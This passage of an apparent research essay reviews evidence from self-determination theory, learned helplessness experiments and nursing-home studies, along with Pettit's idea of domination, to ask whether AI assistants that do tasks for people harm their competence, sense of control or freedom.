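| Autonomy | 0.37 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| Relatedness | 0.20 | -0.04 to 0.45 |
| Psychological health | 0.29 | 0.14 to 0.45 |

These results let us roughly compare a survey slope with the gain from an intervention. The programmes raised people's sense of being supported by 0.64 standard deviations. If the correlation of 0.42 between autonomy support and life satisfaction were entirely causal, we would expect life satisfaction to rise by about 0.42 × 0.64 = 0.27 standard deviations. The actual gain in psychological health was 0.29. The close match is partly luck, since the two figures come from different studies and measure different outcomes. Still, if support were only a marker of lives that were already going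 well, the gain would have been far smaller than predicted, and there is no sign of that here.

The benefit may not last. At the final follow-up, which ranged from one week to 30 months after the programmes ended, the effect on psychological health was 0.14, with an interval from -0.09 to 0.36. Only ten studies measured this, so the effect may have faded or may be hard to detect. Few of the 73 studies kept participants from knowing which group they were in, and people who know they are getting something special may report feeling better for that reason alone. The programmes also used about seven more supportive techniques than the comparison groups received, so it is hard to credit the gain to competence in particular.

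In a second analysis, *Self-determination theory interventions for health behavior change*, Sheeran, Wright and colleagues (2020) included only randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations on behaviour such as exercise, diet and smoking. This fell to about 0.15 after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish favourable results. Perceived competence and autonomous motivation (acting because one values or enjoys the activity) both helped explain why the programmes worked. The effect is small, however, and healthier behaviour is not the same as flourishing.

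There is therefore reasonably good evidence that people benefit when others support these needs. There is much less evidence about what happens when someone gains control but loses chances to be competent, because almost none of these programmes combined the two. The harm from losing those chances could also vary between parts of life. Bureau, Howard and colleagues (2021) found in *Pathways to Student Motivation* that, across 144 samples of students, competence predicted self-determined motivation better than autonomy or relatedness did. They contrast this with earlier research on workplaces, where autonomy was the best predictor. An assistant that takes over a pupil's homework may therefore damage motivation more than one that takes over an employee's paperwork at the employee's request.

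### A jigsaw puzzle in a nursing home

In *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (1982), the physician Jerry Avorn and the psychologist Ellen Langer reported a small experiment in which help did replace people's own effort. They randomly assigned 72 nursing home residents to three groups. They helped the first group put together a simple jigsaw puzzle, encouraged the second but left the work to them, and left the third alone. When they later compared how well the residents did the puzzle, the encouraged group had improved, while the helped group did worse than the group left alone.

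The helped residents did worse than both the encouraged group and people who were left alone, so the help itself seems to have harmed their performance on the puzzle. A lack of attention from others probably doesn't explain this, since the helped residents had company while they worked. They may have concluded from the help that they weren't capable of doing the puzzle. Another possible explanation is learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because nothing they do seems to matter.

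The experiment supports only a narrow conclusion. The groups averaged about 24 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. All the participants lived in an institution and may already have doubted what they could still do. The task was a puzzle, which is a minor part of anyone's life, and Avorn and Langer compared the groups' performance, not their flourishing.

The design also fails to separate competence from autonomy. The experimenters decided who would get help, so the helped residents had less chance to act competently and no say in whether they were helped. Self-determination theory predicts that uninvited help is worse than help a person asks for. The experiment doesn't show how residents would have done if they had asked for the same help, as people usually do with an AI assistant.

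### Doing the task or teaching it

In *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations* (2002), the social psychologist Arie Nadler distinguished dependency-oriented help, which supplies the full solution to a problem, from autonomy-oriented help, which gives people the means to solve it themselves. This distinction fits the puzzle experiment well. A tutor gives dependency-oriented help by writing a pupil's essay, and autonomy-oriented help by showing the pupil how to build an argument. Nadler was mainly interested in relations between groups of unequal status, where help that keeps the weaker group dependent can also preserve the stronger group's higher status.

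His use of "autonomy" is closer to independence than to what Deci and Ryan mean by the word. A traveller who asks an interpreter to handle a conversation receives dependency-oriented help in Nadler's sense, but acts quite autonomously in theirs. Keeping the two ideas apart gives four cases, and self-determination theory makes a different prediction about each:

| What the assistant does | Autonomy | Competence |
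|---|---|---|
| Does the task because the person asked | Satisfied | Little gain from this task |
| Teaches the task because the person asked | Satisfied | Likely to rise |
| Does the task uninvited | At risk | Little gain, and a loss if the help implies inability |
| Insists on teaching the task | At risk | May rise, if the person cooperates |

Teaching isn't always the best way for an assistant to help. It takes the person's time, and most people don't want a lesson in contract law each time they sign a lease. An assistant that refused to translate a menu until the diner had tried to read it would be pushing them into independence, which Deci and Ryan regard as a form of control. Teaching also can't help much when the obstacle is a permanent disability rather than a lack of knowledge.

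### Giving up one task to keep another

The psychologist Margret Baltes gave the best reason to think that accepting dependence can make people better off. She spent much of her career studying older people in nursing homes and in their own homes, work she summarized in *The Many Faces of Dependency in Old Age* (1996). She also found a lot of dependence that their surroundings had encouraged. Staff tended to respond when residents acted dependently, for example by waiting for help with dressing, and to take little notice when residents managed by themselves, so a resident who wanted company had a reason to do less.

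But Baltes also saw that dependence in one part of life can help to preserve activity in another. An old person who spends the whole morning washing and dressing may have no strength left for visitors or a walk. If they let a carer wash and dress them, they can save that strength for something they value more.

The argument is part of selective optimization with compensation, a broader theory of ageing that she developed with her husband, Paul Baltes. Shin and Park (2022), in *Social support and psychological well-being in younger and older adults*, summarize the theory as saying that people who are losing some of their abilities select the tasks they can still do well, keep up their best performance in the areas that matter most to them, and compensate for the rest. On this account, people can protect their sense of competence by focusing on fewer activities.

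Shin and Park's survey of 823 South Korean adults is loosely consistent with this. People with more support from spouses and friends were happier and less depressed. Satisfaction of the needs for autonomy and relatedness explained part of the link, but the survey did not find that competence did. This was true both for people over 60 and for younger adults, so it doesn't show that competence matters less with age. Competence may still matter for happiness, even though support from family and friends seems to help in other ways. The survey measured support by how caring and understanding people found those close to them, so it provides little evidence about practical help with tasks.

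Baltes's argument considerably strengthens the case for AI assistants. Someone who lets an assistant handle insurance claims in order to spend more time on carpentry may gain both control and competence. In terms of the invented model, their skill at claims might decline while their skill at carpentry grows, and carpentry could easily be worth more to them. A study that tested only their skill at handling claims would find a loss and miss the larger gain in carpentry.

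The argument works only if people put the effort they save into something they value, and they may not. An older person who gives up dressing themselves has made a trade only if they use the saved effort for something like seeing friends, rather than sitting alone. The argument also assumes that people know which abilities they can do without. Someone of 85 has had a lifetime to find out what they care about, but a student of 15 who never learns to write may not discover until much later what writing would have been worth to them. Finally, the trade requires an assistant that leaves the valued activity alone, which an assistant that maximized empowerment would have no reason to do. If it could make a carpenter's furniture faster and in more designs, taking over the workshop would increase what the carpenter could bring about, and by that measure would be an improvement.

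## Learned helplessness: whether outcomes depend on what a person does

Skill is of little use to a person if nothing they do makes a difference. From the 1960s onwards, psychologists studied how animals, and later people, respond to that situation. They let some subjects control an unpleasant event and exposed others to the same event without control. In these experiments, unlike in the surveys, the researchers chose who had control, so the subjects who had it were not more skilled or better off to begin with. This makes the experiments a fairly direct test of whether control itself does any good, although most measured how well subjects coped with a later task, which is only a small part of flourishing.

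### The yoked experiment

In a yoked design, two subjects receive identical events but only one can control them. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), Seligman and Maier used this design to find out why dogs that had received electric shocks often did not try to escape later ones.

The researchers compared three groups of eight dogs. On the first day, they strapped the dogs in two of the groups into a hammock and gave each dog 64 painful shocks. Dogs in the escape group could end a shock by pressing a panel beside their head. Dogs in the yoked group had the same panels, but pressing them did nothing. Each of their shocks lasted as long as the escape group's average at the same point in the series, so the total came to 226 seconds. The third group received no shocks.

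A day later, every dog went into a box divided in two by a shoulder-high barrier. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. A dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier within those ten seconds, or end it by jumping afterwards.

| Group | Average failures to escape, out of 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
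| Yoked | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shock | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The shocks alone can't explain the difference, because the escape dogs had received as much shock as the yoked dogs. The groups were small, and Seligman and Maier had dropped two dogs that never learned to press the panel, which could have left the escape group with the quicker learners. But Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, report the same failure to escape in a larger sample. About two thirds of some 150 dogs failed to learn to escape after inescapable shock, compared with about 5% of dogs that had received none.

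Control kept the shocks from making the escape dogs worse at the new task, but it did not make them better at it than dogs that had never been shocked. If the same is true of people, control may help them most when something bad is happening, and rather little when life is going smoothly.

### What it means to have control

Seligman and Maier's explanation was that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks, and expected the same in the box. This became known as learned helplessness. To make the idea precise, Maier and Seligman compared two probabilities: how likely an outcome is when the subject performs some act, and how likely it is when the subject does not. Contingency is the difference between them:

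$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{act}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no act})$$

If an animal gets food half the time when it presses a lever and a fifth of the time when it doesn't, the contingency is 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3. If it always gets food when it leaves the lever alone and never when it presses, the contingency is -1, but the animal still has control because it can get food by not pressing. A subject has no control over an outcome when the contingency is zero for everything it could do.

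Many psychologists at the time considered only the first probability. For the disconnected lift button, that probability is 1, because the doors always close after someone presses it. But they would have closed anyway, so the second probability is also 1 and the contingency is zero.

Maier and Seligman held that subjects who experience outcomes they can't affect make less effort, become more distressed, and are slower to notice when an action does work. In one experiment they cite, students solved a series of anagrams that all had the same letter order. Among students who weren't depressed, those who had earlier heard loud noise they couldn't stop needed an average of 6.9 correct answers in a row before they spotted the pattern, compared with 4.5 for those who had been able to stop the noise and 3.7 for those who had heard none. Some helpless dogs likewise jumped the barrier once, escaped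 the shock, and then went back to enduring it. Giving control to someone who has long gone without it may therefore not be enough, because they may not notice that they have it.

### Early control as protection

In a second experiment, Seligman and Maier tested whether first having control would protect dogs from the effects of losing it. They randomly assigned 27 dogs to three groups of nine. The pre-trained dogs learned to escape shock in the box, spent the next day in the hammock receiving shocks they could not end, and returned to the box on the third day. The untrained dogs received the same inescapable shocks without the earlier escape training. The comparison dogs had the escape training and lay in the hammock, but received no shocks there.

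The pre-trained dogs escaped about as well as the comparison dogs, while the untrained dogs failed much more often. Researchers call this protective effect immunization. Seligman and Maier later put nine more dogs in the box and gave them shocks that jumping did not end. Those dogs went on to do as badly as the untrained ones, so familiarity with the box doesn't explain the effect.

The pre-trained dogs also pressed the useless panels in the hammock more often than the untrained dogs. This persistence achieved nothing that day, but it helped on the third day, when jumping worked again. Early control had kept the dogs ready to use control once it returned. The experiment didn't test how they would have fared if control had never returned.

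Later work with rats found that the protection can be broad and long-lasting. In these experiments, a rat could end shocks to its tail by turning a small wheel. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes adolescent rats that had this control once and were still protected from the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later, as adults. Control over shock also protected rats from the effects of defeat by another rat a week later, although the defeat took place on a different floor of the building with different experimenters.

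### Maier and Seligman reverse their theory

According to Baratta and colleagues, passivity is an unlearned, default response to prolonged aversive events. Animals can learn that they have control, and detecting control suppresses the passivity. Maier and Seligman now hold this view, but for decades they believed nearly the opposite, that the yoked animals had learned something harmful and the escape animals had been spared it.

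Both theories predict that yoked animals will fail and the others will cope, so the original experiment could not show which theory is right. The evidence for the revised theory comes from research on rats' brains. Shock strongly activates neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem, and these neurons release the chemical messenger serotonin into areas that govern fear and escape. When a rat can end the shock, part of its medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, detects that the outcome depends on what the rat does and reduces the activity of the serotonin neurons.

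Researchers tested this by switching the prefrontal region off with a drug. The rats still learned as quickly as usual to end the shocks by turning the wheel, but afterwards they behaved like rats that had never had control. In other rats, researchers activated the region during shocks that the animals could not end, and these rats later escaped well.

The same region is necessary for immunization. Amat, Paul and colleagues (2006), in *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress*, gave rats control over shock and then exposed them to uncontrollable shock a week later. The earlier control reduced their serotonin response to about the level that controllable shock normally produces. Rats lost this protection if the region was inactive during either session. They also lost it if a drug stopped the region from making new proteins during the first session, which suggests that experiencing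 control physically changes the region.

A defender of the original theory could reply that rats with a disabled prefrontal cortex can't tell that the wheel works, and so learn that they are helpless. But researchers have also produced the passive behaviour by stimulating the serotonin neurons directly, without any shocks, so there was no lack of control to learn about. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a commentary on the revision, still considers the evidence insufficient to deny that helplessness is learned. The original theory suggests that an AI assistant should avoid teaching people that their actions are futile. The revised theory suggests that people also need chances to find out that their actions work.

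Those occasions may have to be unpleasant. Activating the prefrontal region without shock did not immunize rats, and Baratta and colleagues suggest that a person who experienced only good events might never acquire the protection. If so, an assistant that removed every difficulty before its user noticed could leave the user less able to cope with one it couldn't remove. This is an extrapolation from rats, and Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, say the claim that people can learn controllability through training is still a hypothesis.

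The animal findings have other limits. The passivity that follows a single session of uncontrollable shock usually lasts only two or three days, so it is a poor match for human depression, which can last for months. Control over the shock also leaves many stress responses unchanged. Rats with and without it show equal rises in stress hormones, similar immune reactions and the same loss of interest in sugar water.

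Most of this research used male rats, and control did not protect female rats. Females learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but relied mainly on a brain system for habits, which responds to cues without tracking whether an action still causes its result. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex, the females shifted to the goal-directed system that males used, and control then protected them. Nobody knows whether men and women differ in the same way. The finding suggests that using control successfully may not be enough to protect an individual if the action has become automatic.

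### Noise, puzzles and shocks in people

Experiments on people have mostly used loud noise. Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, gave some of his 96 students a button that stopped a harsh tone and others a button that did nothing, while a third group heard no tone. All of them then had to stop a tone by sliding a knob to the correct side. Students whose button had done nothing failed more than half the trials, compared with 13% for those whose button had worked and 11% for those who had heard no tone.

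Hiroto's groups, however, heard different amounts of noise. The tone lasted five seconds each time for students who couldn't stop it and 1.4 seconds on average for those who could. In *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) matched the durations and found that helplessness carried over between quite different tasks. Students who had heard inescapable noise solved fewer anagrams, and students who had worked on unsolvable puzzles were worse at escaping noise. Each group had only eight students, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

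Hiroto also varied what he told students about the knob. He told half of them that stopping the tone depended on their skill, and the other half that he controlled the solution and they would have to guess. Students told that Hiroto was in control avoided the tone in about 3 of 18 trials, compared with about 6 for the others, although the knob worked identically for everyone. Believing that someone else is in charge may discourage people from using control they have. However, the instructions about guessing also suggested that luck mattered, and what students were told did not affect how often they failed to stop the tone once it had begun.

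In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, Wang and Delgado (2021) studied whether control can reverse passivity in people. On each trial, 22 volunteers could try to avoid an unpleasant four-second tone or give up and accept a two-second one. At first, trying never worked, and people tried less and less. Wang and Delgado then let about half of the attempts succeed, and people began trying again. Those whose attempts recovered most also had the most activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, roughly the region expected from the rat research.

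The experiment is less clear than it looks. When trying never worked, giving up halved the length of the tone, so the "passive" choice was the sensible one. Once half of the attempts succeeded, a person who always tried heard an average of 0.5 × 4 = 2 seconds of tone, the same as a person who always gave up. The volunteers believed that success depended on when they pressed the button, but the timing made no difference. The experimenters restored people's effort by granting them control that brought no benefit, apart from any satisfaction they got from winning.

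Evidence on the human brain is mixed. In *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, Limbachia, Morrow and colleagues (2021) scanned pairs of people who received identical shocks and loud sounds, which only one member of each pair could stop. Control reduced the response in two brain areas linked to anxiety. It did not change how much people sweated, a common measure of stress, and Limbachia and colleagues found a difference near the prefrontal region only after relaxing their statistical threshold. The human results therefore support the idea that control matters, but give weaker support to the revised theory's account of how it works.

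### Why people think they lost control

In *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (1978), Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale revised the original theory because it couldn't explain why the same loss of control leaves one person briefly frustrated and another in lasting despair. They proposed that the effects depend on how people explain the loss. In their account, helplessness lasts longer when people blame a stable cause, such as lack of talent, than when they blame an unstable one, such as tiredness. It spreads to more parts of life when they blame a global cause rather than a specific one. Blaming an internal cause, meaning that they think they are less able than others like them, also damages their self-esteem.

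Their examples are a father who can't save his child from incurable leukaemia and a student who keeps failing however much he studies. Nobody could save the child, so the father's helplessness is universal. The student believes that others can pass and he can't, which makes his helplessness personal. Both may stop trying, but only the student is likely to think less of himself.

A tenant who has always let an assistant write to the landlord might one day have to write without it. If they think "the service is down today", any helplessness they feel should be brief and limited to the letter. If they think "I can't deal with anything official any more", it should last longer, spread to other tasks and be more painful. The actual loss of control is the same in both cases, so the difference in harm would come from how the tenant explains it.

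Self-esteem also depends on whom people compare themselves with. Abramson and colleagues point out that a schoolchild loses no self-esteem by failing at problems that only professional mathematicians can solve. If people see an AI assistant as the child sees those mathematicians, its superiority shouldn't hurt them much. The comparison is harsher if their coworkers can still do the work without help.

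Some experimental evidence supports this account. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, depressed people did much better on anagrams when they blamed an earlier failure on the difficulty of the problems rather than on their own incompetence. An assistant could encourage the less harmful explanation by truthfully pointing out, for example, that a form confuses nearly everyone.

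### Control that the experimenters supplied

The subjects in these experiments had control only because researchers had arranged it, for example by wiring a panel to end the shock. In the immunization experiment, Seligman and Maier took the dogs' control away the next day. The control still protected the dogs, although they had no lasting resources and pressing panels or jumping barriers was no use to them elsewhere. These findings therefore support only the condition that outcomes must depend on the subject's own act. They count against the view that control is worthless unless a person has earned it or can keep it.

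Asking an assistant still differs from turning a wheel. Amat and colleagues made the task harder as the rats improved, up to four full turns of the wheel for each shock. A request takes much less effort, and none of these experiments let a subject end a shock by asking someone else to do it. The results for female rats also leave open whether a request made out of habit would protect the person making it.

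Outside help can restore a sense of control. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (1968), Seligman, Maier and Geer repeatedly forced helpless dogs to make the movement that ended the shock, which helped them overcome their failure to escape. *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975), by Seligman and Gwyneth Beagley, reports that similar help can prevent passivity. Rats that the experimenters "put through" an escape jump, and that learned it, did not become passive, but their yoked partners did. An assistant could do something similar for a person who has given up on job applications by working through one with them until they get a reply. Sending fifty applications without telling them would not show them that their own efforts can work.

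Help that arrives whatever a person does is a different case. The nursing home residents who received help with a jigsaw puzzle may have experienced it this way, if they felt that the pieces would go in with or without them. Maier and Seligman expected even pleasant events to cause helplessness if the events came regardless of behaviour. In a pigeon experiment they describe, birds that had received free food were slower to learn to peck a lit disc than birds that had worked for their food. Critics replied that the free-food birds had simply learned to stand by the food hopper, which interfered with pecking. A follow-up experiment designed to address part of this objection had the same result.

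According to the revised theory, passivity is a reaction to aversive events, so free groceries that arrive each week without being requested shouldn't make anyone helpless. They also wouldn't teach anyone that their actions have an effect.

### From contingency to channel capacity

Contingency is closely related to empowerment. Take one act that a person either performs or doesn't, and one outcome that either happens or doesn't. Let *p* be the probability of the outcome if they act, *q* its probability if they don't, and *x* how often they act. The information that the outcome carries about the act is

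$$I = H\big(xp + (1-x)q\big) - xH(p) - (1-x)H(q)$$

where *H*(*u*) = -*u* log₂ *u* - (1 - *u*) log₂(1 - *u*) measures the uncertainty of an event with probability *u*. Channel capacity is the largest value of *I* over all choices of *x*.

If *p* equals *q*, the contingency is zero. The terms then cancel for every *x*, so the capacity is also zero. If *p* and *q* differ at all, the outcome carries some information about the act, and the capacity is above zero. Maier and Seligman's condition for having control is therefore the same as the condition for having more than 0 bits. For a person whose assistant can order groceries, the figures are:

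| When the assistant orders | *p*, if the person speaks up | *q*, if they say nothing | Contingency | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Only on request | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Unless the person objects | 0 | 1 | -1 | 1 bit |
| Unreliably | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.07 bits |

Between the extremes, cases with the same contingency can have different capacities. With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0, the contingency is again 0.3, but the capacity is about 0.18 bits, more than twice the figure in the last row.

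An assistant that always orders a person's groceries doesn't raise their score on an empowerment measure by doing so. If the person used to decide whether groceries came, they have lost that control, and their score for this outcome falls from 1 bit to 0. An assistant that maximized empowerment would therefore have a reason to avoid the kind of help that looks most clearly risky in light of the helplessness research. But an unrequested gift can still raise empowerment. A person who receives a car without asking had no control over its arrival, but they can reach more places afterwards.

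The measure is less sensitive to whether people know they have control. Rats got no protection while their prefrontal cortex was switched off, even though they could still end every shock. Similarly, suppose an assistant would stop ordering groceries whenever the person objected, but never mentioned this. A calculation that counted objecting among the person's possible acts would still give them 1 bit, even if they never found out that they could object.

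In the eight-room building, contingency follows the same pattern as empowerment. It is 1 for both residents while the assistant is there, and only the resident with keys keeps it afterwards. Nothing in the helplessness experiments suggests that the resident who asks the assistant would do worse before it leaves.

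## Control that someone else can take back

Two experiments from the 1970s come closer to showing what happens after granted control ends. Both gave residents of American homes for older people a little more say over their days. In one, the arrangement ended with the study, and the residents who had benefited later declined. In the other, it stayed in place, and the benefit seemed to last. Both studies were small, and they differed in several other ways, so they don't establish that granted control does harm once it ends.

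### Student visitors who left

In *Effects of control and predictability on the physical and psychological well-being of the institutionalized aged* (1976), the psychologist Richard Schulz arranged for college students to visit people in a retirement home. He randomly assigned 40 residents to four groups, which Schiamberg, Chin and Spell (1985), in *The Ecology of Older Adult Locus of Control, Mindlessness, and Self-Esteem*, describe as follows:

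| Group | Visits |
|---|---|
| Choice | Residents decided how often students came and how long they stayed |
| Schedule | Residents knew the times in advance but had no say in them |
| Random | Students came at random |
| No visits | No students came |

Schulz kept the amount of visiting the same in the choice, schedule and random groups, much as a yoked design would. By the end, residents in the choice and schedule groups were healthier, more active and in better spirits than the others. Residents who got random visits fared about the same as those who got none.

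But residents who chose their visits did no better than residents who only knew the schedule. Schulz concluded that predictability alone could explain the benefit. The schedule group had no control over the visits, since the students came at the same times whatever the residents did. Knowing the times may still have given them some control over the rest of the day. Someone who expects a visitor at three on Tuesday can nap beforehand or save up a story to tell.

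Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up 24, 30 and 42 months after the visits ended, and reported the results in *Long-term effects of control and predictability-enhancing interventions* (1978). One of their measures, recorded in the World Database of Happiness' *Study Schulz & Hartman-Hanusa (1978)*, rated residents' zest for life from 1 (completely hopeless) to 9 (extremely enthusiastic). The choice and schedule groups had declined sharply, while the other two had stayed stable.

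Losing the students' company can't be the whole explanation, because the random group lost it too and did not decline. But that group had gained little from the visits, so it had less to lose. The schedule group declined along with the choice group, so the follow-up is better evidence about losing something dependable than about losing control.

It is also weak evidence, because each group had only about ten people. If one of ten residents has a stroke and drops from 7 to 1 on the zest scale, the group's average falls by 0.6 points. With groups this small, a difference must be at least about 1.3 standard deviations for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To detect an effect of 0.29, which Ntoumanis and colleagues found for programmes that support people's psychological needs, a study would need about 190 people in each group. Small studies that do find an effect also tend to overestimate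 its size.

A larger Swedish trial suggests that a benefit can end without leaving people worse off than if they had never had it. *Preventive home visits postpone mortality* (Sahlen, Dahlgren and colleagues, 2006) compared 196 healthy pensioners, whom health workers visited twice a year for two years, with 346 who received no such visits. During the trial, 27 per 1,000 of the visited group died, against 48 per 1,000 of the others. After the visits stopped, the difference disappeared. However, the difference during the trial could have been due to chance (the death rate without visits was 1.79 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 3.40), and the visits offered health care rather than control.

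### A speech and a house plant

Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that nursing home residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost no decisions to make. They tested this in a home in Hamden, Connecticut, where the administrator held a meeting on each of two floors. On the fourth floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves and encouraged them to make decisions such as how to arrange their rooms. Each could also choose a plant to look after. On the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for residents, who received plants that the nurses watered.

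Three weeks later, the fourth-floor residents were more alert, more active and happier than the comparison group. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* gives the happiness scores:

| Floor | One week before the speech | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (own responsibility) | 6.31 | 6.65 | +0.34 |
| Second (staff's responsibility) | 5.99 | 5.84 | -0.15 |

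When the researchers returned 18 months later, nurses' ratings and health records were still better on the fourth floor. Fewer fourth-floor residents had died, 7 of 47 (15%) compared with 13 of 44 (30%) on the second floor, and this finding made the study famous.

The researchers miscalculated the strength of this evidence and published a correction a year later. They had first given a z-score of 3.14, meaning that the difference was more than three times its expected random variation. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, quotes the corrected figure as 1.73, along with the researchers' advice that the mortality result needed "a more cautious interpretation". Green (2014), a psychologist who looked up the correction, gives the figure as 1.74 and the probability of so large a difference arising by chance as about 8%, whereas psychologists usually require less than 5%.

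The data also can't establish Hall's conclusion that there was no true effect on mortality. The death rates differed by about 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points lower on the second floor to about 32 points lower on the fourth. A very large benefit, no benefit and a slight harm are all compatible with these figures. Even if responsibility did halve the death rate from 30% to 15%, a study would need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

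The way Langer and Rodin formed the groups is a more serious problem. They chose two floors whose residents had similar characteristics and picked at random which floor would hear which speech, so any other difference between the floors could have affected the results. Hall suggests that one floor might have had fitter residents, more sunshine or more diligent staff. With only one floor in each condition, no statistical adjustment can rule this out. The happiness scores also came from only 45 people, about half of the residents.

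The psychologist Stuart McKelvie defended the study in the e-mail discussion that Green joined. He reread both papers and found no serious errors of method. He noted that the people who rated the residents did not know which treatment each had received. This kept the raters' hopes from biasing their scores, but a difference between the floors could still have affected the results.

The psychologist James Coyne counted 848 scholarly citations for the plant study and only six for the correction, according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?*, a column in McKnight's, a trade publication for nursing homes. Coyne also thinks that people may do better with plants because caring for them changes health-related behaviour. A resident who bends and stretches to water a plant gets some exercise, whether or not they feel responsible for it. *The distinctiveness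 of human aging II* still cites Langer and Rodin as having shown that giving residents more discretion and responsibility benefits their health.

Other researchers have tried similar programmes. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* found greater gains in perceived competence and self-esteem among residents who received more choice and responsibility, though the comparison group had only 14 people. *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, in the World Database of Happiness, describes an experiment that gave some of 40 residents responsibility for a bird feeder outside their window and for telling staff when the food ran low. This resembles asking an assistant to act, since the residents' control over the feeder depended on someone else refilling it. But studies this small can't replace a trial that randomly assigns many homes.

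### Why one benefit faded and the other seemed to last

The simplest explanation is that a benefit that depends on control lasts about as long as the control does. In Hamden, the fourth-floor residents still lived in the same home after the researchers left, and could go on making decisions and watering their plants. In Schulz's study, the students stopped coming, so there were no more visits to choose or predict.

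Schulz and Hanusa preferred an explanation based on the 1978 revision of learned helplessness theory, which holds that the effects of gaining or losing control depend on what people think caused the change. The Hamden speech encouraged residents to credit themselves for their control, and they could expect their own abilities to last. The retirement home residents had good reason to credit the students, who were outsiders and likely to leave. Schulz and Hanusa proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

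The two experiments can't decide between these explanations, because they differ in both respects:

| | Residents had reason to credit themselves | Residents had reason to credit others |
|---|---|---|
| Control continued | Langer and Rodin | Neither study |
| Control ended | Neither study | Schulz |

To separate them, researchers would have to fill in the empty cells. For example, they could encourage some residents to see the visits as the result of their own planning, then end the visits for everyone. If credit is what matters, those residents should decline less than the others. The upper right cell, which neither study tested, is the most relevant to AI because it describes a person who keeps their assistant and knows that the assistant does the work.

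It would be risky for an assistant to try to protect its users by persuading them that they deserve credit they haven't earned. Schiamberg and colleagues warn that misplaced self-reliance in people with limited abilities can be as self-defeating as giving up when control is available. Someone who wrongly believes they wrote the appeal against their benefits decision might feel fine after the assistant that wrote it is gone, and then miss the next deadline. Giving people credit for what they actually did, such as spotting the mistake in the decision, avoids this problem.

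### Depending on help that never stops

Many people in nursing homes will need help with washing and dressing for the rest of their lives, so they are in roughly the position of someone whose help is never taken away. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) combined 18 studies of such residents. Experiencing more autonomy had a correlation of 0.33 with better outcomes, including mental health, physical health and willingness to rely on carers. Feeling controlled by others had a correlation of -0.16 with the same kinds of outcome.

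These figures can't show what caused what, since healthier residents may have more choices. The review found only two randomized trials. In one, residents who received support for their autonomy became less anxious, and in the other they became more active. *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, a plan for a further trial, holds that both physical ability and the ability to make meaningful choices matter to residents.

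As in the research on adolescents, there is little sign that dependence in itself makes people feel worse. But these studies measured how residents felt and functioned, and a resident could feel entirely autonomous while relying on a carer who could stop helping tomorrow without answering to anyone. Some philosophers believe that this resident lacks something important even if the carer never stops.

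### The kind master

The best-known defender of this view is the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that freedom is the absence of domination. On his definition, one person dominates another if they have the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. He later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", meaning that the person subject to the interference has no control over it. In either version, a person can be dominated without anyone actually interfering. A slave whose master is too kind ever to give an order is still dominated, because the master could start at any time.

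Pettit's book *Just Freedom* (2014) uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but nineteenth-century law and custom allow him to forbid nearly all of it. Pettit thinks Nora is unfree even in the choices Torvald leaves to her, because she makes them only with his permission.

Pettit's argument for this begins with a point from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. If freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a prisoner could become free just by no longer wanting to leave. Berlin thought this absurd, and concluded that freedom depends on how many doors are open, including doors a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit extends the argument in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011). Suppose a doorkeeper would lock one of the doors, but the prisoner flatters them into leaving it open. Pettit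 argues that if people can't free themselves by changing what they want, they can't do so by flattering the powerful either. He concludes that freedom requires that the doors be open and that no doorkeeper have the power to close them at will.

In the eight-room building, the resident who relies on an assistant has a doorkeeper, unlike the resident with keys. In Pettit's view, this makes the resident with the assistant less free, even if the assistant opens every door for the rest of their life. The doorkeeper might be the assistant or the developer who can change what the assistant does. Pettit's account applies to agents with a will, so anyone who doubts that an AI system has one can still apply the account to the developer.

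Pettit describes three ways in which domination tends to make lives worse, though a person might be unfree in his sense and still flourish. People subject to someone else's power live with uncertainty about what that person will do. They have to watch that person's moods and try to please them. And everyone, including themselves, knows that they have a lower status. A user probably doesn't have to flatter an AI assistant, but they might avoid asking it about subjects that could get their account suspended, which is a form of the second harm.

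### Is the risk of interference all that matters?

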